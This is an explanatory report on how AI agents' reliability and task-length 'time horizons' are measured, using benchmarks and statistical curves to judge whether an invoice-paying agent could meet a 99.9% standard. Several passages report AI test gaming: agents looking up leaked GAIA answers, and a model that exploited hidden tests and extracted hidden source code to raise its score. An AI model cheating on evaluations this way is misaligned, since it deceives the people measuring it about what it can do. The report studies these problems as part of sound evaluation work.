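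The harm weights don't suit the payments company. The worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, while under the company's own limits, a diverted payment run costs 20,000 times as much as a late payment. The company would do better to keep the compliance score and replace the weights with its own losses.

The judge, GPT-4o, may also be unreliable. It is older than most of the models whose logs it evaluates, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model introduces reliability problems of its own. They plan to have people validate the scores. The harm scores also probably rest on very little data. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, every agent's harm score is either 0.50 or 1.00, as one would expect if the judge had found only a few violations or none.

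### A corrected formula and leaked answers

Rabanser and colleagues published early results in February 2026 and a corrected version at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, after four readers spotted a mistake in the consistency formula. The original formula compared the variation between runs with the largest variation possible at that success rate, but it used a statistical adjustment meant for estimating a wider population from a sample. With five runs, this made the ratio 1.25 for every task where the results were not unanimous, giving a negative score that the software replaced with zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded three times, and the consistency score first published was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

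The other problem was that agents could find the answers to GAIA. Princeton University's account of the corrections describes three leaks. The correct answer was in a folder the agent could open. The names of other folders revealed that the task came from GAIA. Because many questions require web browsing, agents could also go straight to websites that host copies of the answers, and the researchers found that many did. They removed the answers, disguised the folder names and blocked the common answer websites.

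Other faults had lowered agents' scores. Agents failed every task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing, and they could open files but had no equivalent way to write them. Since some errors raised the early scores and others lowered them, nobody can correct those scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a company blog post, still cites those numbers, reporting that success rates on GAIA rose by 0.21 a year while reliability rose by 0.03, a sevenfold gap. The figures come from the early version, with 14 models, the faulty formula and the leaked answers. The broad finding still held after the corrections, but a forecaster should not use the sevenfold gap in a calculation.

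### Has reliability really lagged?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which success rates rose rapidly. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The group suggests that τ-bench's airline tasks make steady behavior easier because they have fixed rules and a small set of tools. That would be mildly encouraging for the payments company, whose agent would also work with fixed rules and few tools.

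The apparent size of the lag depends partly on how the group builds its overall score. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weight, and acknowledges that this choice is subjective. On the tracker, the consistency of outcomes makes up only a ninth of the total. Robustness to faults and to changed formats makes up two-ninths, and most agents have little room to improve on either because they already score close to 1.

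The tracker's overall reliability score does not separately count discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. The predictability score is the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and its result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that is right 80% of the time can score 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence on every task. This helps explain how the most accurate agent can rank third of 15 for overall reliability even though its confidence barely helps identify failures.

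How far reliability lags behind success rate also depends on the scale. Overall reliability on the tracker runs from 0.69 to 0.87, which looks like a small difference next to success rates of 17% to 80%. Reliability lags by much less when both are measured by how far they fall short of a perfect score. The shortfall in reliability drops by more than half, from 0.31 for the least reliable agent to 0.13 for the most reliable, while the shortfall in success rate drops by about three-quarters.

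The separate scores are better evidence than the total because they don't depend on the weights used to average them. They show that the best agents still give different results from run to run, and that most can't detect their own failures.

Both could still depend on the tests. Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of the work agents do, and the group used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and passes back the results) for each. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect results. According to the home page of *HAL*, Princeton University's agent leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on a test of reproducing scientific results when the researchers replaced their own scaffold with one that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. After also fixing some grading errors, they declared the benchmark solved. A firm with a well-built scaffold might therefore get much better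 results than the tracker suggests. On the other hand, setting the temperature to zero removes a source of variation that many real agents have, so the study may overstate their reliability.

### Evidence on newer models

The newest model in the tracker dates from May 2026, and AI companies have released several stronger ones since. Recent company-run benchmarks cover these newer models, but they report success rates, which don't show whether an agent would pass the same task again.

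Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* has 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. The gap between Gemini and GPT-6 Astra is only four tasks, so the ranking means little. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax work in which they must search a client's records and notice problems the client has missed. To pass, an agent must earn at least 95% of the marks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best model tested, passes 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passes 4.8%.

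These pass rates are lower than those on the tracker because the tasks are harder, so they don't mean that agents have become less reliable. But they show that the newest agents are still far from 99% on long professional work. Both companies sell data and services to AI developers, so they have some financial interest in tests that current models fail. An invoice that takes a clerk an hour is probably easier than most of these tasks, so neither benchmark's pass rates can be used to estimate the payments agent's reliability.

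*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines repeated runs with reworded tasks and injected faults, as the Princeton group does, but it also varies the intensity of the rewording and the faults. The idea comes from chaos engineering, in which software engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. Testing at several intensities could show a buyer how much disruption an agent can take before its success rate collapses.

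### A trial for the payments agent

No public benchmark is large enough to check whether an agent meets the company's limit. Running the 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 results, so a single failure is a failure rate of 0.8%. Even if the runs were independent, an agent that failed 1% of the time, ten times the limit, would have a 27% chance of passing all 130. Repeated runs of the same task provide less information than independent runs would, because they can't show how the agent would handle a task outside the set.

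The company would learn more by testing the agent on its own records. Suppose it takes 200 of last year's invoices, connects the agent to a dummy payment system and runs each invoice five times. The agent gets 170 invoices right every time, 20 right in four runs out of five, and 10 wrong every time. Its average success rate is 93%, its pass@5 is 95% and its pass^5 is 85%.

Of the 70 failed runs, 50 come from the ten invoices that the agent always gets wrong. If those invoices share a feature that ordinary software can recognize, such as a foreign currency, the company can send all invoices with that feature to a clerk. That leaves 20 failures in 950 runs, or 2.1%. The company had to run the agent on each invoice more than once to learn which failures it could remove this way.

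If all 20 remaining failures were late payments, the agent would narrowly miss the company's 2% limit for minor mistakes. If one of them was a payment to the wrong account, the measured rate of lost payments would be 1 in 950, almost exactly the 0.1% limit. But one failure is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The company should also add forged notices of new bank details to the trial, because last year's invoices may contain too few frauds to test for the failure that worries the company most.

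## Measuring the length of task that agents can complete

A trial on last year's invoices would show the company how well an agent works now, but not how fast agents are improving. Measuring improvement requires a scale that stays useful for several generations of models. Most benchmarks don't last that long, because new models soon pass nearly every task. METR's scale lasts longer because its tasks take a skilled person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

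### From timed experts to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For tasks without reliable timings, METR relies mostly on expert estimates. In January 2026, it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, all of which software can grade (METR, 2026).

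The agent then attempts every task in six separate runs, each of which passes or fails. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct their scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rates and the logarithms of the task lengths. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two count as much as the step from one hour to two. The curve can be written as

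*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and β works out at about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore about a tenth of its 50% horizon, or 1 hour 10 minutes. The curve predicts an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task.

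To find the margin of error, METR redraws the tasks and runs at random many times and fits a new curve to each draw.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. According to METR, agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people. Repeating a task also doesn't make it longer. The invented company's 10,000 invoices are a one-hour task done 10,000 times, so they don't require a 10,000-hour horizon.

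A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% rate overall doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's professionals also come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The company's clerks take an hour per invoice, but they already know the suppliers. If a new clerk would need two hours, the company should use the prediction for two-hour tasks, which for Claude Opus 4.6 is 75% rather than 82%. Both predictions are far below the 99.9% the company needs, and neither comes from a test on invoices.

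### The series so far

The table shows some of the leading models and their release dates, except that the last two dates are when METR published its results. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January update. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The last two values come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

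| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
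| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on scoring | none |

All of these use the 228-task suite. In November 2026, METR published new results with longer and more open-ended tasks in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

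### Three months, four months or seven

Forecasters quote several doubling times for the 50% horizon, and the differences come mostly from which models they include. METR's January update gives three:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (over six months) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (over four months) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (about three months) | 17 times |

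The longest figure matches the seven months that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported when it introduced the method. Kwa and colleagues already suspected that progress had sped up in 2024. METR did not rerun models from before 2023 on the new suite, so the 196-day trend combines those models' scores on the old suite with newer models' scores on the new one.

Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper, even though the models were the same. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. The new suite steepened the trend by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

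The 89-day figure is especially open to doubt because it covers only about two years, METR published no interval for it, and it depends on the models with the least certain horizons. Only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more have measured human times. One of Kwa's colleagues has pointed out that if METR's estimates for the others are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. The 131-day figure is better supported because it has an interval of 107 to 161 days and every model was tested on the same suite.

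Even if the acceleration is real, it may not extend to work like paying invoices. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI, found faster improvement mainly in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, so AI companies can train models on them by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

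### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To locate an agent's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually passes and some that it usually fails. The suite has few tasks that the strongest agents fail. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports, and none takes over 30 hours. Beyond that, the curve is a guess based on its shape at shorter lengths. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

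The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was already wide, running from 5.3 to 66 hours, or more than three and a half doublings. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) concludes that nobody knows whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artifact. METR has responded to complaints about too few long tasks mainly by adding more. In January, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which reduced the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

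Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol difficult to measure. METR (2026), which tested the model before its release, defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Using its standard agent software, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model. In one task, the agent built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

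If METR scores such runs as failures, the horizon goes down, and if it scores them as successes, the horizon goes up. The range was 11.3 to over 270 hours, and METR trusts neither end. The upper figure is at least nine times the length of any task in the suite, so it says very little about what the agent can do. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though the post hardly flatters the model.)

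METR has since used other kinds of test. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five difficult tasks, including competing to train a small language model quickly and assessing a set of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Such tests may show more about the strongest agents, but they don't extend the earlier series of task-length measurements, so a forecaster who wants a long trend still has to rely on measurements from before mid-2026.

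### How much depends on the statistics

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of one doubling, so it would move a forecast date by one to two months. METR then reviewed its other assumptions, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main test case because its horizon estimate was the most sensitive to them.

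| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

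The second row is odd because better results on short tasks lower the 50% horizon. Under the logistic model, a capable agent almost never fails a very easy task. Real agents sometimes do, and fitting the curve to those failures flattens it, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks and the 80% point to shorter ones. The 12-hour estimate is therefore partly a result of failures on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

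The drop in the third row comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a public set of machine learning research problems on which Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the suite's public tasks. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

METR also estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its professionals fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its staff's estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks in such data are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best agents. The size of the correction needed is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction in these horizons from zero to 60%.

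Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon of recent models, but nearly all the resulting estimates fall within the published interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than the statistics, often a factor of two in either direction. These errors matter less for the trend, which ranges from minutes to hours. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 were 6 hours instead of 12, it would be one doubling lower, which is a delay of about four months if horizons double every 131 days.

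### Does the 80% horizon lag behind?

The payments company cares more about the 80% horizon, because 80% is closer to the reliability it needs. In 2025, the 80% horizon seemed to be falling behind. The table gives values from the old suite, taken from posts by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong and from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

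| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. This resembles the Princeton group's finding that reliability improves more slowly than success rates.

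But METR derives both horizons from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, *h* and β, so an agent that improves on very long tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon without doing any worse on short ones. One of METR's researchers calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one. Errors in the task lengths also tend to lower the 80% horizon.

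The March review includes a test of whether the slopes really differ. METR removed one group of similar tasks at a time, predicted the results on that group from the remaining tasks, and found that predictions were best when every agent had the same slope. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon (about a fifth, judging by the figures for Claude Opus 4.6), so the two must double at the same rate. The apparent lag in 2025 could therefore be mostly noise. It could also be real, since a common slope may predict best only because the suite is too small to measure each agent's slope well.

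METR says the trends for 50% and 80% success are very similar and expects higher success rates to follow them. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly about software, and horizons in other fields can be very different. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's driving software was growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

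If the company's agent has to click through the accounting software as a clerk does, a 12-hour horizon might shrink to between 7 and 18 minutes, assuming the 2025 ratios still hold. If it can exchange data with the software directly, the work is more like the programming tasks that METR tests.

Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with how often models succeeded, though expensive jobs presumably take longer. The METR researcher who mentions this result says he still doesn't know why.

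Critics also object that the tasks are unrealistic. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while tasks at work often depend on other people and have changing goals. METR largely agrees. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and METR later found that performance drops substantially under holistic scoring, in which a grader judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR therefore rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people who share the chart often imply something close to it.

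The November update tested some of this messier work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Paying an invoice takes less judgment than either task, and checking whether the money went to the right account is fairly easy. The objection is therefore weaker for payments than for research, unless someone is trying to deceive the agent.

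### Horizons inside companies

Data from actual work offers a partial check on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

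METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts a success rate of about 70% on a three-hour task, so agents did much worse on OpenAI's real tasks in October than an older model did on the benchmark. Epoch AI found a similar shortfall. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the institute's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of employees.

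In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, a critic of fast AI forecasts, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR has no reliable measurements of such recent models. But Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, and slower growth is a more serious problem for a forecaster than a low starting point.

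OpenAI's published rates are consistent with that argument. Fitting METR's curve to the two rates for March and the two for October gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The calculation is very rough because it uses two points per curve and estimates success on 15-minute tasks from results on tasks of two hours or more. OpenAI's staff may also have given their agents harder work as the agents improved. Still, the result suggests the company should not assume that the METR trend applies to its payments agent at high success rates. It would do better to repeat its invoice trial with each new model and measure how quickly the failures decline.

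## Estimating performance at 99% and beyond

The payments company wants an agent that loses at most one payment in 1,000, but METR publishes time horizons only for 50% and 80% success. METR explains that estimating a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. Small choices in the analysis and faulty tasks would also affect the estimate much more. For example, if the grader is broken on one task in 100, even a perfect agent scores 99%.

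Forecasters therefore infer the 99% horizon. They assume a rule for how success falls as tasks get longer, fit it to the task lengths where METR has data, and extend it to much shorter tasks. The estimate depends heavily on which rule they assume.

### Independent steps and half-lives

As in the earlier calculation for ten-step payments, an agent that gets each of *n* independent steps right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*^*n*, if one mistake ruins it. The number of steps that an agent can complete with probability *s* is

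*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Success per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 99% | With 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 | none |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | 10 |

Each extra nine of accuracy per step makes the feasible task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that an improvement in step accuracy too small to notice on a short test can make a large difference on a long one. The payments agent, with ten steps per payment, needs the accuracy in the bottom row of the table.

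However good the agent is, it can complete about 69 times as many steps at 50% reliability as at 99%, and 693 times as many as at 99.9%.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to time in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not yet failed, its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is always the same. Minutes are measured in a skilled person's working time, as in METR's horizons. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, equal to its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour ones.

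Ord drew this curve over METR's 2025 results for six agents and judged that it fit about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He didn't run a formal comparison, and he presented the model as a baseline for finding departures. He had already found one in METR's data on people, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would leave them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

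### Three curves from one horizon

Hamilton (2026) replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull curve, which medical researchers and engineers use for survival times. Its second parameter, *k*, lets the hazard change as the task goes on. The hazard falls if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out. METR's own curve is log-logistic, with a slope β.

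Writing T_p for the horizon at success rate *p*, the three curves give these ratios:

- Constant hazard: T_p / T_50 = ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)
- Weibull: T_p / T_50 = (ln(*p*) / ln(0.5))^(1/*k*)
- Log-logistic: T_p / T_50 = (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The table below applies them to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks can measure with any confidence. It uses a *k* of 0.6. For the log-logistic curve, it uses a β of about 0.87 (0.6 / ln 2), based on the assumption that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time a task doubles in length.

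| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 26 min | 14 minutes | 83 seconds | 690 |
| Weibull | 2 h 25 min | 42 minutes | 50 seconds | 1 second | 54,000 |
| Log-logistic | 3 h 14 min | 1 h 16 min | 5 minutes | 20 seconds | 2,900 |

The longest estimate is about twice the shortest at 80%, 17 times the shortest at 99%, and nearly 80 times at 99.9%.

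On one-hour tasks, the length of a payment, the imaginary agent would succeed 96% of the time under constant hazard, 88% under the Weibull curve and 92% under the log-logistic curve. To reach 99.9% on such tasks, it would need a 50% horizon of 690 hours, 54,000 hours or 2,900 hours respectively. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, those are projects of four months, 27 years and a year and a half. (All of this counts every kind of failure, while the company's 0.1% limit covers only lost payments.)

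METR's 80% horizons offer a partial check. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Starting from 12 hours, the table's settings imply an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes under constant hazard, 1 hour 49 minutes under the Weibull curve and 2 hours 25 minutes under the log-logistic curve, all longer than METR's figure. The comparison is not quite independent, because METR takes its 80% figure from a log-logistic curve fitted to this model alone. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also includes a method that doesn't assume a curve shape, and that method gives nearly the same 80% horizon.

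The constant-hazard curve has no parameter left to adjust, so it cannot fit both of Claude Opus 4.6's horizons. It came closer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, compared with a prediction of about a third. For Claude Opus 4.6, the Weibull curve fits both horizons with *k* = 0.49 and gives a 99% horizon of 7 seconds. The log-logistic curve fits them with β = 0.59 and gives 19 seconds, whereas constant hazard would have given 10 minutes.

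Even if the type of curve were settled, the 99% horizon would still depend heavily on the slope, β. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the log-logistic curve to METR's public data. For ten strong models on the current suite, β ranged from 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.01 for Gemini 3 Pro. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a slope of 0.61 gives a 99% horizon of 30 seconds, while a slope of 1.01 gives 10 minutes. A 99% horizon should therefore be reported with the curve and slope used to calculate it.

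### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of view

Hamilton fitted both the Weibull and the log-logistic curve to METR's results. His estimate of *k* was below 1 for every model and for people, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, these figures mean that agents and people both become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but that the decline is smaller for agents. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting their errors.

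Hamilton found that neither curve clearly fitted better overall. The Weibull fitted better for seven language models and the log-logistic for another seven, and a combined analysis slightly favored the log-logistic. The two curves are almost identical in the middle, where the data are, and diverge at the ends. He estimates that telling them apart on easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably independent of one another, whereas METR has 228.

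In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his assumption of a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He now thinks his earlier curve overestimates agents' success rates on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, which are the tasks that matter for high reliability.

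Ord also points out that *k* has hardly changed as models have improved. Progress has come from changes in the Weibull curve's scale parameter, which stretches the whole curve. If that continues, the 99.9% horizon will double whenever the 50% horizon does, so the ratio between them will stay as large as it is now.

He reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. In the table above it is about a sixth, because the slopes differ. Hamilton's post says in a single sentence that the Weibull 99.9% horizon is 10 times shorter and then that it is 100 times shorter. The gap widens with each additional nine of reliability, so he probably meant the tenfold figure for 99%. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but his main conclusion is that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". That seems right, and his preference for the Weibull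 shouldn't carry much weight in a forecast.

All three curves also assume that an agent's success rate approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, which may be false. METR tried a version of its curve that levels off at 99.5%, because research suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. This version predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the original. Under it, no task is short enough for a 99.9% success rate, so the payments agent would never qualify, however long its 50% horizon became. METR did not choose 99.5% carefully, and better models might well raise the ceiling. Still, the data that forecasters use to estimate a 99.9% horizon are not enough to establish that one exists.

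Task length may also be a poor measure of difficulty in the range where some 99% horizons fall. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) allows the relation between human time and difficulty to be curved rather than straight, and its model predicted unseen results better than METR's. It found that two-minute tasks are nearly as difficult for AI models as 30-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Two of the 99% horizons in the table, 5 minutes and 14 minutes, fall between 2 and 30 minutes, so an agent whose 99% horizon grew from 5 to 14 minutes might hardly have improved.

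### A mixture of easy and impossible tasks

Hamilton's falling hazard comes from comparing different tasks, not from observing agents become less likely to fail as they work. METR observed that agents fail less often on long tasks than their failures on short tasks would suggest, but this can happen even if the hazard never falls within any task.

Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for an agent and half are easy, whatever their length. On hard tasks it has a 50% chance of failing in each hour, and on easy ones a 1% chance. Both hazards are constant. Someone who can't tell the two kinds apart would see this:

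| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 99% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 98% | 61.5% | 17% |
| 3 hours | 12.5% | 97% | 55% | 11% |

The apparent hazard falls by more than half because the hard tasks account for a shrinking share of the successes. Ord mentioned this in 2025 as a possible explanation for the human results, since METR's professionals also differ in ability.

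METR's results contain a good deal of this kind of mixing. GPT-5 either always passed or always failed about two-thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models, with 83% of the sets of repeated runs being all passes or all failures. That share would be about 60% if each run were independent and its success rate depended only on the model and the length of the task.

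A company needs to know which explanation is right. If the hazard falls during a task, the payments agent is most likely to go wrong early in an invoice, and the company should put its checks there. If the tasks are a mixture, the company could send the impossible invoices to a clerk, and the agent might then succeed on the rest far more often than any curve predicts for one-hour tasks in general.

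Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which affects what a horizon means. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length from the rate on a task drawn at random. Using the random draw makes the 80% horizon about a tenth as long, because some of the tasks drawn will be unusually hard. A statistician who does some work for METR commented that the random draw is the right basis, and it also suits a company that can't choose which invoices arrive.

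### What repeated runs can show

Zhao's paper formalizes the argument about mixtures by proving that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from a mixture of tasks whose hazard rises. If the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve, METR's curve rules out only values of *k* below β, which is 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which of the remaining values is correct.

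Repeated runs of the same task help, under some assumptions. To pass a task twice, an agent has to survive twice the risk of a single run. If the hazard is constant, a task twice as long also carries twice the risk, so the chance of passing a one-hour task twice should equal the chance of passing a two-hour task once. If the hazard rises during a task, the equivalent task is less than twice as long, and if it falls, more than twice as long. In general, the equivalent task is 2^(1/*k*) times as long, or 3.2 times for *k* = 0.6.

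Zhao estimated *k* from the two sets of run-level results that METR has published. Converted into these multiples, the main estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 1.4, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 1.9. On METR's older suite, the estimates for the five strongest models (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) run from about 1.2 to 1.35, and all five intervals lie below 2. These five estimates use only pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together might share a technical fault. A clearly falling hazard would require an interval entirely above 2, and no model had one in any of the main analyses.

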